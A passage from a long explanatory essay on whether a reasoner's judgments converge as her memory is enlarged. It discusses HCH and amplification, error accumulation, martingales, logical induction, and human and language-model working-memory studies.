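Kennaway objected that if Hugh asks only smaller questions, the machine gives him the same answer he would have reached alone, only faster. This is roughly right for the conjecture, provided that "alone" includes a very long life and perfect notes. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a tree with ten levels could solve if everyone had one day and ten questions. Such a tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to material without reading it, but he said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it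 was less optimistic too, and pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Nobody in the tree has more than a day's experience of the subject, however large the tree gets.

The result also depends on the person at the top. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an Arbital essay that develops a close relative of HCH, Christiano considers a four-year-old who can consult her own considered answers. Her views on political economy would be no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't know what to ask. An adult with the same help would probably play perfect chess by asking about the position after each possible move, and repeating this until every line of play ended. Christiano hopes that adults have passed a threshold that lets them do this for other subjects too, but chess is an easy case because its rules determine the smaller questions.

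A billion copies of Hugh aren't available, so a practical version would use a predictor. Christiano defines HCH^P, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH^P. HCH^P can be no more capable than P. In a comment, Rafael Harth builds it in stages. HCH^P_0 is P's learned prediction of the person's answers, each later HCH^P_n is P's learned prediction of the previous stage's output, and HCH^P is the limit as n → ∞. Presumably each later stage has to predict a person who is consulting the previous stage, since only predicting the previous stage's output would add nothing. Harth adds that nobody could reach this limit, because it would take infinitely many training runs, one for each stage.

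### Training each model on the last

A finite part of Harth's sequence is still useful. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, which criticizes the approach, summarizes the general recipe in one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the person and A[n] is the current model. Amplify means having many copies of the model help her, and Distil means training a new, faster model to do what she and the copies did together.

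The recipe offers a way to judge Z, the huge background text in Christiano's plan for learning the prior. Charlie Steiner asked Christiano whether the idea was to break Z into chunks and use copies of the model f that had learned from smaller texts. Christiano confirmed this and stressed that the person's own answers remain the standard at every round.

Suppose the first model learns to answer questions about texts of 1,000 words by imitating a person who has read them. Developers then give the person a text of 10,000 words in ten chunks. She asks the model about each chunk instead of reading it herself, then combines the ten replies into an answer. She does the same for many other texts, and a second model learns to predict her combined answers. That model can take texts of 10,000 words, so in the next round she can handle 100,000. After nine rounds, the latest model accepts a trillion words.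 A tree of people would need more than a billion copies of her to answer one question about a text of that length, but with this method one person only has to produce enough examples in each round for a model to learn from.

The text grows longer, but a human still combines the answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, says that a model repeatedly trained to imitate a person assisted by that same model approaches HCH. This holds only with infinite training data, model size and training time. Otherwise, the sequence may approach something else.

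The choice of training questions matters. Arbital's essay points out that almost all possible strings of text are meaningless, so a predictor could answer 99.999% of random questions correctly and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. The proposed remedy is to train it on the kinds of questions that people and models ask it in their work.

In a more cautious variation from 2025, each person consults an advisor only slightly smarter than she is. The goal is to guarantee that advice she chooses to seek won't harm her by her own standards. A critic of that proposal doubts that imitation can achieve even this much. A model trained on her answers may reproduce what she knows now but not how she would learn over the next few months. If so, the first model trained to imitate her lacks much of her ability, and later rounds of training can't restore it.

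### What an organization of small memories can miss

Notes, trees and chains of models all replace one large memory with an organization of small ones. This loses very little when somebody can write the task out as a procedure. Arbital's essay shows how to carry out any computation that fits in a gigabyte of memory. Each question contains the entire current state of the computation, so no one has to remember earlier steps. The person advances the computation by one step and asks a copy to continue from the new state.

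Judgment is harder to pass along. In the last section's example, every group of seven statements looked independent whether or not all eight were. If a person who can consider only seven statements at a time gives each of eight copies of herself a different group of seven, every copy will report that its statements are independent. She gets the same eight reports either way, so she can't tell whether all eight statements are independent. A deeper tree of copies doesn't help if everyone in it reports on at most seven statements.

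She could ask the copies to shorten the statements until she can hold all eight in memory at once. The result then depends on whether the short versions keep the detail that connects them, and the copies don't know which detail that is. Suppose a trial record fills forty volumes, and the copy who reads the first leaves out the fact that a witness wears glasses. In the last volume, the case depends on what that witness saw while in bed at night, probably without glasses. The person at the top could ask about glasses only if she already suspected they mattered.

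She could also assign a copy to every possible group of seven pages. A record of 1,000 pages would need about 190 quadrillion copies, which is possible because the tree is imaginary. These copies would catch any connection that needs seven pages or fewer, but would miss one that nobody can see without reading eight pages together. Hubinger raises a similar doubt about trees of people, which may be unable to reproduce intuitive flashes of insight. HCH won't solve hard problems if they require such flashes, but it should be fine if a person can always break a problem into easier ones. Proofs and sums are good evidence that people can do this, but people have already worked out how to divide the labour in those subjects.

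In principle, a large enough tree could also simulate the enlarged brain from the first construction, neuron by neuron. The copies would only carry out the steps of the simulation, and the tree would give the verdict of a reasoner who sees everything at once. But the copies would need a complete description of that brain before they started, including how it searches a million places and what it forgets, so someone would still have to choose how to enlarge the brain.

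### How small errors add up

Every stage should change some verdicts, since that is the point of adding memory. Drift is a change that the extra memory doesn't justify, such as one caused by a misread note or by a model that has learned an answer slightly wrong. If each step preserves a verdict with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that the verdict never changes in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A yes-or-no verdict can also flip back by accident, which raises the chance that it matches the original after 100 steps to about 0.57, not much better than a coin toss.

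If the chance of error at step n is only 0.01/n², the chances for all the steps add up to 0.01 × π²/6, which is less than 0.017. The verdict then has a more than 98% chance of getting through the whole infinite sequence without an error.

In general, let e_n be the chance that step n corrupts the verdict. The chance that any step does so is at most

e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + …

By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, if this sum is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many steps go wrong, so errors alone can't keep the verdict changing for ever. If the sum is infinite and the errors are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many steps go wrong. For numerical verdicts, if the error at stage n moves the verdict by at most e_n and the sum of the e_n is finite, then that sum limits how far all the errors together can move the verdict.

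The errors must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the chance of error at step n is 0.01/n, the sum is infinite, although it grows so slowly that a verdict has an even chance of surviving about 10^30 steps. No real system would run long enough for this to matter, but a definition that takes a limit has to account for it. A steady 1% error rate also ruins the limit, but it would preserve a verdict through nine rounds of training with probability 0.91, which might be good enough in practice.

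This problem affects some constructions more than others. The builder of an enlarged brain makes each stage directly from the actual person, so stage 51 doesn't inherit the mistakes of stage 50. But the person reflecting with unlimited computing power carries her mistakes forward. If she has a 99% chance of keeping a conviction through each year, she has a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* thought that preventing such drift would be far too hard for one person.

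In a tree, errors accumulate across people. If each person in the dossier example makes a mistake 1% of the time, all 57 people at depth two get their sums right with probability 0.56. At depth three, with 400 people, the probability is 0.02. Many of these mistakes would be too small to change the verdict, but a single false lemma can invalidate a proof. Each new level has seven times as many people as the one above it, so the error rate per person has to fall by more than a factor of seven from one level to the next.

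Checking could achieve that. Suppose that people one level below the top have their work checked once, people two levels below have it checked twice, and so on, and that each check independently catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The error rate then falls tenfold per level while the number of people rises sevenfold, and the errors in the whole tree add up to no more than about 0.033 at any depth. The weak point, according to Arbital's essay, is that checkers make mistakes too and might introduce more errors than they remove. Christiano's intuition is that careful people would remove more than they introduce. But the checkers here are copies of the person they are checking, so they are likely to overlook the same things. If even one mistake in a thousand gets past every copy, extra checks can't push the error rate below a thousandth of the unchecked rate, and the sum is infinite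 again.

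## Must the verdicts settle as memory grows?

The verdicts need not settle. They can change for ever even if the construction works without error, because nothing in the idea of a larger memory limits how often a reasoner may revise her opinion. Suppose a dossier concerns whether a man was at the scene of a burglary, and each consideration undermines the one before it. A neighbour says she saw him there. The neighbour is short-sighted. She was wearing glasses. The optician had given her someone else's glasses. If the dossier continues like this without end, a sensible reasoner will answer yes at stage 1, no at stage 2, yes at stage 3 and so on. She makes no mistake at any stage, because nothing she has read so far undermines the latest consideration.

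A numerical verdict, or credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), can also go on changing for ever, even if each change is smaller than the last. Suppose that from stage 10 on, the person's credence moves by 1/n at stage n. It rises until it passes 0.9, falls until it drops below 0.1, then rises again. The sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + … has no upper bound, so the credence never stops crossing between these levels. Each crossing takes a memory about 2.2 times as large as the one before, which makes about 17 crossings between stage 1,000 and stage 1 billion.

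To guarantee that the verdicts settle, we have to assume something more about the person. Several assumptions would be enough, and some are much easier to believe of a human being than others.

### A procedure that finishes

The simplest guarantee applies to someone who follows a fixed procedure, as people do when adding numbers. If the procedure reaches an answer to q using s units of memory, every stage from s on gives the same answer. A run at a larger stage starts in the same state as the run at stage s, and each step depends only on what is in the memory at that moment, so both runs take the same steps and the extra memory stays blank. For example, decoding the sentence about the clerk, the lawyer and the judge requires room for three nouns, and a reader with room for five million reaches the same result.

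The guarantee fails if the procedure depends on the size of its own memory. A procedure that answers yes when the number of memory places is even and no when it is odd will never settle. A more natural example is a procedure that keeps reading until the memory is full and then answers. The person treats the dossier this way, since at stage 50 she stops after the fiftieth consideration only because she has no room for another. Her verdict on the original dossier does settle, but this is because the weights shrink and alternate in direction. The guarantee would apply if she instead stopped when one side was ahead by some fixed margin, provided that this eventually happened.

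So the assumption is that the amount of room doesn't affect how she thinks or when she stops. People probably don't satisfy it. A student with twice as many blank pages may well write a longer essay and reach a different conclusion.

The procedure also needs a default answer for when memory runs out before it finishes. If the default is no, the verdict changes at most once as memory grows. It changes from no to yes if the procedure would output yes given enough memory. It stays no if the procedure would output no, or would never finish in any amount of memory.

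### A limited number of changes

Any yes-or-no verdict that can change only a limited number of times must settle, because one of the changes has to be the last. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) called a property a k-trial predicate if a machine can determine whether any given number has it while changing its answer at most k times.

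Suppose the question is whether the burglary file contains an eyewitness report but no confession by somebody else. The person says no until she finds an eyewitness report, then says yes, and returns to no if she finds such a confession. She changes her answer at most twice, however long the file is, because each of the two searches can succeed only once. Putnam proved that the k-trial predicates are exactly those that one can build from such searches with "and", "or" and "not". If a question combines n pairs like the eyewitness report and the confession, she needs at most 2n changes.

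Few questions of judgment have this structure. A later page may show that a confession was false, for example. An institution can still impose a limit. In a country with three levels of courts, the higher courts can reverse a verdict at most twice. But the appeals end because the law limits them, and there may be plenty left to argue about. If we allowed the reader of the burglary dossier ten changes of mind, she would settle on yes at stage 11, but if we allowed her eleven, she would settle on no at stage 12. The choice of limit therefore determines her final verdict.

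### Weaker and weaker corrections

In some constructions, each stage hears the verdict of the previous one before it answers. HCH is one example. Suppose the person thinks that her smaller selves tend to get carried away, so the more confident the previous stage was, the lower she sets her own credence. Let a_n be the credence at stage n, and suppose that

a_(n+1) = 0.8 − 0.5 a_n.

If the first credence is 0, the next is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.8, and the one after that is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The sequence continues with 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525 and approaches about 0.533. This limit is the rule's fixed point, the credence she would give after consulting a previous stage that had given the same one. Solving a = 0.8 − 0.5a gives a = 0.8/1.5 = 8/15.

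Subtracting 8/15 from both sides of the rule shows why the sequence gets there:

a_(n+1) − 8/15 = −0.5 (a_n − 8/15).

The distance from the fixed point halves at every stage, and the credence alternates between being above and below it. After ten more stages, the distance is less than a thousandth of what it was. The limit doesn't depend on the starting point. If the first credence is 1, the next ones are 0.3, 0.65, 0.475 and so on, and they also approach 0.533. The same argument works for any rule that brings any two different credences closer together by at least some fixed proportion.

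This assumes that the person responds to the previous stage less than one for one. If she lowered her credence by the full amount, with a_(n+1) = 0.8 − a_n, the sequence would start at 0 and alternate between 0 and 0.8 forever. A yes-or-no verdict allows no partial response. Her verdicts will never settle if she always contradicts the previous stage, and will settle immediately if she always repeats it.

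The rule also has to stay the same, or at least approach some fixed rule. A larger memory usually brings new considerations, which might replace the 0.8 with another number. If the number alternated between 0.8 and 0.6, her credence would eventually alternate between about 0.667 and 0.267. Damping limits the influence of the previous stage, but something must also limit the influence of new considerations.

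Even when a credence settles, the yes-or-no verdict might not. If the person answers yes whenever her credence exceeds 0.5, the sequence from 0 gives no, yes, no, yes, no, and then yes at every later stage. If the threshold is 8/15 instead, her answer changes at every stage, because the credence keeps alternating between above and below 8/15. The original dossier has the same problem if the threshold is exactly the natural logarithm of 2.

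### Expecting no change on average

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident today. This suggests a condition on the credences:

J_n(q) = the average value of J_(n+1)(q) that stage n expects, given everything it knows.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each consideration favours it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. After one favourable consideration, the person's credence is 0.6. The next consideration will be favourable with probability 0.52, which would raise her credence to 0.692, and unfavourable with probability 0.48, which would return it to 0.5. Her expected credence after the next consideration is therefore 0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.5, or 0.6, the same as her current credence.

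Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as credences do, converges with probability 1. The proof imagines a gambler who can buy and sell a ticket at a price equal to the current credence:

1. He buys a ticket whenever the price is below 0.4 and sells it when the price rises above 0.6, so each completed round trip earns him more than 0.2.
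2. The prices are fair at every stage, so no strategy can make a profit on average.
3. His only possible loss is on a ticket that he hasn't yet sold, and he paid less than 0.4 for it. His gains from completed round trips therefore can't average more than 0.4, which means no more than two round trips on average.
4. If the price had any chance of making infinitely many round trips, the average number would be infinite. The probability of that is therefore 0.

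The same argument works for any other pair of prices. A credence that never settled would have to cross the gap between some pair of fractions infinitely often. For each pair, the probability of this is 0, and since we can list all the pairs, the probability that it happens for at least one of them is also 0.

The theorem requires that no stage lose information that an earlier stage had. If a person remembers only the latest consideration, her credence might be 0.6 after each favourable one and 0.4 after each unfavourable one. Each is the right credence given what she remembers, but she will almost certainly switch between them for ever. Summaries can cause the same problem. If a copy leaves the witness's glasses out of a report, everyone who relies on the report lacks that information.

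A less obvious weakness is that the probability in "with probability 1" is the person's own. Before she opens the dossier she can be certain that she will settle, but the actual dossier may be one to which she gave no chance. Suppose the compiler put in two favourable considerations, then four unfavourable, then four favourable, and kept alternating in groups of four. Her credence would swing between 0.69 and 0.31 for ever. Doob's theorem would still hold, but she would have been wrong to assume that the considerations are independent.

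### Proofs in a misleading order

The examples so far give the person new evidence at each stage. But more memory would also let her draw more conclusions from the evidence she already has, and ordinary probability theory doesn't model this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability say that a conclusion is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%.

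The verdicts may not settle even with the natural repair of treating proofs as evidence and updating on each as it arrives. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that, for any computable probability distribution that updates on proofs in a certain Bayesian way, somebody can present valid proofs in an order that prevents convergence.

For example, suppose the person gives a statement X a credence of 1/2. A troll knows that another statement, Y, is provable, but she thinks Y is as likely true as false and unrelated to X. He shows her a proof that X implies Y, which he can do because any statement implies a provable one. The proof rules out one of the four combinations she considered equally likely, the one in which X is true and Y is false. X is true in only one of the remaining three, so her credence in X falls to 1/3. Then he takes another provable statement, Z, that she is just as unsure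 about, and proves to her that if X is false, Z is true. This rules out half of the remaining cases in which X is false, so her credence returns to 1/2. He can repeat these two steps for as long as he has provable statements that she hasn't recognized.

She mistakenly treats the proofs as if they had turned up by chance. The troll could have proved just as easily that Y follows if X is false, so his choice of implication is no evidence about X. A follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, argues that predicting his behavior would not protect her, because manipulation is fairly easy even for a troll who lacks the computing power to find the most effective proofs. *An Untrollable Mathematician* later described a reasoner who avoids this problem. That reasoner's beliefs become fully consistent in the limit as long as her environment eventually asserts every logical truth, whatever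 else it asserts.

For the memory proposal, this means that even valid reasoning from a fixed body of material may not settle. A person with enlarged memory will come across some implications before others, and that order can mislead them even if nobody intends harm.

### A market that nobody can milk

*Logical Induction* solves the problem differently. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in each statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in a statement on day n is 0.5, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems one after another.

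A trader exploits the market if his possible losses stay within some fixed limit while his possible gains have no limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" remained at 50 cents for ever. A trader could buy a share every day and, once the theorem had appeared, make 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit if he has to work out his trades in a reasonable time. (More exactly, the time must grow no faster than some power of the number of days.)

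The price of every statement therefore settles. Suppose that some statement's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy at the low price, wait, sell at the high price and start again. He would make at least 20 cents each time, so his profits would grow without bound. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices can't behave like this.

The full proof has to correct two faults in this strategy. One is that the trader switches abruptly from doing nothing to buying a whole share, while the rules require his trades to vary continuously with the price. He can instead start buying when the price falls below 45 cents and increase his purchases until he owns one full share at 40 cents. In the same way, he starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by the time the price reaches 60. The other fault is that he might buy 10 shares before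 he sells, then 100, then 1,000, so that his possible losses grow without limit. To prevent this, he keeps track of his holdings and never owns more than one share. With these changes, his cash after any number of trades is at least

−$0.50 + $0.05 × (the total number of shares he has bought and sold).

If the price keeps moving between the two extremes, the total number of shares traded grows without limit, and so does his cash. He can never lose more than 50 cents, because a share is never worth less than zero.

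The trader follows almost the same strategy as Doob's gambler. Doob assumes fair prices and concludes that the gambler can't win on average, which allows exceptions of probability 0. The definition of a logical inductor rules out the trader's profits without exception. The trader would also make his money entirely by buying and selling, so he never has to find out whether the statement is true. The argument therefore applies even to statements that nobody could prove or refute.

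Such a reasoner can exist. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute suitable prices for any process of deduction, whatever order it publishes theorems in. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one large trader, with a cap on what each member can lose. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, no matter which statements are true. The gains over all the days add up to less than $1. The search requires traders to respond continuously to prices. If a trader bought at every price up to 50 cents and sold at every higher price, there might be no price at which he wanted to do neither.

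The prices also become logically consistent in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, takes this as a reason to regard the prices as approximations to a consistent set of beliefs. The current price also comes to approximately match the price the reasoner expects at a later date. This follows from the fact that no trader exploits the reasoner, whereas Doob's theorem had to assume something like it.

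To apply the result to memory, we could give stage n the resources that the algorithm uses on day n. It is harder to justify assuming that no efficient trading strategy could make unlimited money from the way the person's credences change. People often change their minds in predictable ways, and a bookmaker who knew someone well could probably take advantage of it. We have no reason to think that a larger memory alone would prevent this. We could define the extension to prevent it, but that would add a rule for managing credences that the actual person doesn't follow. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

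### Each question at its own stage

Even if every verdict settles, there may be no stage at which all of them have settled. For example, suppose a person does sums by the column method, has room for n columns at stage n, and answers no if she runs out of room. We ask her whether 9 + 1 = 10, whether 99 + 1 = 100, whether 999 + 1 = 1,000, and so on forever.

| Stage | 9 + 1 = 10? | 99 + 1 = 100? | 999 + 1 = 1,000? | 9,999 + 1 = 10,000? |
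|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every column eventually changes to yes and stays there, so the limit verdict is yes for every question. But no stage matches the limit. At stage 100 she still answers no to all but the first 99 questions, and at stage 1 billion she still answers no to infinitely many.

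This matters less if the list of questions is finite. If developers have a million questions and the verdict on each settles at some stage, then all of the verdicts have settled by the last of those stages. A reasoner with that stage's memory gives the limit verdict on every question on the list, though a longer list might require more memory.

In the example with the nines, a short program that answers yes to everything would match the limit, but for other sequences no program of any size can. Suppose each question is whether some computer program would ever halt if it had unlimited memory. At stage n, the person runs the program in n units of memory. Because that memory is finite, the program must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, and she can tell which by watching for long enough. She answers yes if it halts and no otherwise. A program that halts uses only a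 finite amount of memory, so she will answer yes from some stage on. If it never halts, she always answers no. Her limit verdict is therefore right for every program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. The person follows a single procedure at each stage, so at each stage she must be wrong about some program, and so must any AI system that runs on an ordinary computer.

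### Has it settled yet?

The person in the halting example can be sure of her answer once it is yes, but a no might still change. Putnam described the general case with a machine that prints a finite series of yeses and noes, the last of which is always correct, though no one need be able to tell which is the last. If we always trust the latest answer, we will make only finitely many mistakes, but as he put it, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer." *Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965), published in the same journal issue, describes the same idea as an endless sequence of guesses. A problem is solved in the limit if, after some finite point, all the guesses are correct and identical.

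No finite number of stages can show whether a verdict eventually settles. A verdict that looks settled might change at a later stage, and one that keeps changing might later stop. Suppose that, in the original dossier, the person answers yes if the support exceeds 0.693147, which is less than 0.0000002 below the natural logarithm of 2. Her answer changes at every stage for about 2.77 million stages and then stays yes. Someone who saw only the first two million stages would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that her answer would never settle.

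Knowing something about the rule behind the verdicts helps us tell when they have settled. If a verdict can change only twice and has already done so, it has settled. With the damped rule, we can calculate how far the credence is from its limit at any stage. But in general, no program can work out when a verdict will have settled from a description of the sequence. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running the halting example until then, and Turing proved that no program can solve it.

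Logical inductors have the same limitation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of $1. If such a program existed, we could use it to decide which statements are provable, and no program can do that for a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. We would search for a proof and watch the price at the same time. If the statement was provable, we would eventually find the proof. If it wasn't, its price would settle below $1, so for a small enough distance we would eventually see the price outside that distance after the calculated day. Even when a credence only rises, and so must settle because it can't exceed 1, there may be no program that calculates, for every distance, when the credence will stay that close to its limit. Ernst Specker constructed a sequence of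 this kind in 1949.

The limit lemma identifies the yes-or-no questions that a computable sequence of guesses can answer in the limit. They are exactly the ones an ordinary computer could answer if it could also look up whether any given program halts. Putnam proved an equivalent result using a simple strategy. Suppose yes and no each have a numbered list of supporting hypotheses, and each hypothesis faces an endless series of tests. At least one hypothesis on the correct answer's list passes every test, while every hypothesis on the other list eventually fails one. At each stage, the person sides with whichever list has the earliest hypothesis that hasn't failed yet. She may change sides many times, but only finitely many hypotheses come before the first one that never fails. Once those have all failed, she always gives the correct answer, although she can't tell that her current hypothesis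 will pass the remaining tests.

So if a computer could work out each stage's verdicts, the limit could answer some questions that no computer can, but not all of them. For example, no computable sequence of guesses settles on the truth about every statement of arithmetic.

### Settling on the wrong answer

In the halting example, the person settles on the truth because her procedure tracks it, but the general conditions for settling don't require this. The damped credence approaches 0.533 because of the numbers 0.8 and 0.5 in the rule, whether or not the claim is true. The person who expects no change on average can also end up confident of something false. If an advocate compiles the dossier using only favourable considerations, and the person takes them to be a fair sample, her credence is about 0.983 after ten of them and continues towards 1.

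A logical inductor settles on the right answer for any statement that can be proved or refuted. For other statements, it may settle on being unsure. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A logical inductor that learns only from the theorems of Peano arithmetic therefore settles on a credence strictly between 0 and 1 that the axioms are consistent, however many theorems it learns.

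A reasoner who says yes to every question settles at stage 1. She follows a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the size of her memory, she never changes her mind, the previous stage doesn't influence her, and on any one question she is right to expect the same credence tomorrow. Of the conditions in this section, only the requirement that no trader can exploit the reasoner excludes her. A trader could sell her shares in "1 + 1 = 3" for $1 each and never have to pay out. He could also sell her a share in a claim and a share in its negation for $2 in total, and would have to pay out only $1. But he would have no such guaranteed profit against someone who never opened the dossier and gave the burglary claim a credence of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 at every stage, since no proof connects the dossier to the claim.

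## What happens to real reasoners when memory grows, and can the trend be extended?

Whether a person's verdicts would settle depends partly on how her thinking would change if she had a larger memory. To test this directly, researchers would have to enlarge someone's working memory one item at a time and ask for her considered judgment on the same questions at each size. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead given people more to remember than they can hold, simulated brains with extra memory capacity, and tested language models, whose memory for text is already much larger than a person's. Most of these studies measure what someone can recall, which doesn't always tell us what she would conclude.

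### People with too much to remember

Bejjanki and Taylor (2026), in *On the limit*, asked people to move a cursor to a target by sliding a stylus on a tablet. The computer rotated the cursor's path by an angle that depended on the target, so a person might have to aim 30 degrees to one side for one target and 90 degrees for another. She could work out the correction each time by rotating the movement in her mind, which takes longer for larger angles, or remember the correction that had worked for that target before.

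In the first experiment, 20 people practised with four targets and learned to correct for the rotations almost perfectly. They took no longer over large rotations than over small ones, which suggests that they were remembering the answers. In the second, 60 people practised with eight targets, and their performance levelled off at about 50%. They turned too far when the rotation was small and not far enough when it was large. Their timing showed little sign that they had switched to working out the corrections.

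A simple simulation produced much the same averages as these people without compromising between the eight corrections, so their averages don't show that they had settled on a compromise. The simulation stores the corrections for three targets, and when another target comes up, it picks at random from the corrections it hasn't stored. Bejjanki and Taylor tried every memory size from one to eight, and three fitted best. The simulation describes the group better than it describes each person, since some people mastered all eight rotations and others learned almost nothing, even though they kept trying.

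A developer who saw only the averages might train a system that imitates people to prefer middling answers, when people were remembering some answers and guessing the rest. The experiment can't show what the same people would do with eight places in memory, because it varied the number of targets rather than people's memory capacity. Every rotation also had a correct answer.

### Grouping things together

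People often make up for a small memory by chunking, which means grouping several items and remembering the group. A shopper can remember "dairy, bread and fruit" more easily than "milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas", but she may forget a specific item, such as the cheese.

Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026), in *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, calculate how far grouping could stretch a memory that can keep only four things active at once. Suppose that someone hears eight words, groups them into four pairs, and then groups the pairs into two halves. To recall the first pair, she opens the first half and then the first pair inside it. The two words are now active, along with the label of the second pair and the label of the second half, which makes four. One more level of grouping would need one more active place and would double the number of words. With C places, the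 most she can recall is therefore

2^(C − 1) items,

or 8 for four places and 16 for five. The journal's reviewers considered the derivation solid but the tests of the theory incomplete.

So even for an actual person, capacity depends on whether we count places or items, and how she uses a place depends on how much she has to remember. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank (2025) simulated a network of two brain regions, one that stores information and one that controls what goes in and comes out. They showed the network coloured bars at different angles, one after another, then tested whether it could report the colour that went with a given angle. Versions that could merge similar colours in storage learned to rely more on merging as the number of bars rose from two to four. Soni and Frank cite evidence that people adjust in the same way.

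A person with a larger memory might therefore split up considerations she had grouped together, as well as add new ones. If she had been treating three complaints about a witness as one vague doubt, she could now examine each complaint separately, find that two are baseless, and change her verdict without reading anything new.

### Learning to use a larger store

Soni and Frank also gave some networks more stores than they needed. With four colours to remember, networks with eight stores that could not merge recalled the exact colour no more often than networks with two stores that could. The eight-store networks guessed slightly less, but they never properly learned which store to read from. On average they read from 2.53 stores at once, compared with 1.08 for the two-store networks, so the right colour often came out mixed with another.

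Having too many items to remember also made some networks leave memory unused. Networks that couldn't merge colours sometimes left one of their two stores empty when they had four colours to remember. After a wrong answer, the learning rule made the network less likely to repeat anything it had just done, including the correct steps.

In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) removed the storage limit by training a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to keep track of symbols with full access to everything it had already seen. The task was still harder to learn when the model had to track more symbols at once. They suggest that human memory may be limited for the same reason. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), transformers did better on a memory task if they showed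 signs of having learned what to let in and out of memory, which supports the idea that managing memory matters.

Real brains may learn to manage memory in ways that the simulations leave out. But if the simulations are roughly right, a builder can't produce stage 1,000 just by adding places to a model of someone's brain. The enlarged person would have to practise using them, and the builder would have to choose the exercises and decide what counted as success. A person who practised recalling details might end up judging differently from one who practised weighing evidence.

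A larger memory can also make learning worse. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2026) found that transformers learned language better when their memory for recent words faded as a person's does. *Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity* (Madhyastha and Adamcova, 2026) reports a similar benefit when there is little text to learn from. Yet the more human-like memory made Thamma and Heilbron's models worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

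### Shrinking a model's memory to human size

If memory size were the main difference between a language model and a person, shrinking the model's memory should make it behave like a person. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated twenty without error. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories made little consistent difference.

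Wang and colleagues then made each model compress what it had read into at most four notes and answer from the notes alone. The models' scores became much more like people's, especially on tasks such as repeating digits, but their mistakes did not. The models with four notes tended to recite the beginning of the list correctly and leave off the end, which people rarely do. Models that had only been told about human forgetting usually gave a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Of these models' wrong answers, 87% had the right length, compared with 55% of people's.

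The four notes were more useful for predicting what people would learn from a text. In a separate test with 100 readers, models picked which of two documents people would remember better. The best model with notes beat chance by 14.7 percentage points, but its accuracy was still below 70%. Other models improved less or not at all.

A model can therefore match a person's score at one capacity without thinking like her. The memory proposal, which would start from a person and go the other way, faces a similar risk. A developer who checks stage 7 only by how much it can recall may miss differences that affect the verdicts of every later stage.

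### Did the model forget, or do a different task?

The n-back task is a standard test of working memory. Someone sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. People get worse quickly as n grows. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong et al., 2023) reported that ChatGPT did too, and concluded that its capacity was similar to a human's.

Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models had misunderstood the instructions. They gave several models 50 series of 24 letters for each task and asked them to name the letter they were comparing. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, found the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9% of the time in the 2-back task. It was still comparing each letter with the one just before, as in the 1-back task, rather than forgetting the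 letters. A middling model, Gemma 2 27B, started the 2-back task correctly but drifted to the 1-back task about halfway through, as its mistakes accumulated. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, found the right letter 99% of the time. At 10-back it scored 57%, rising to 72% after it had seen worked examples of all the easier versions.

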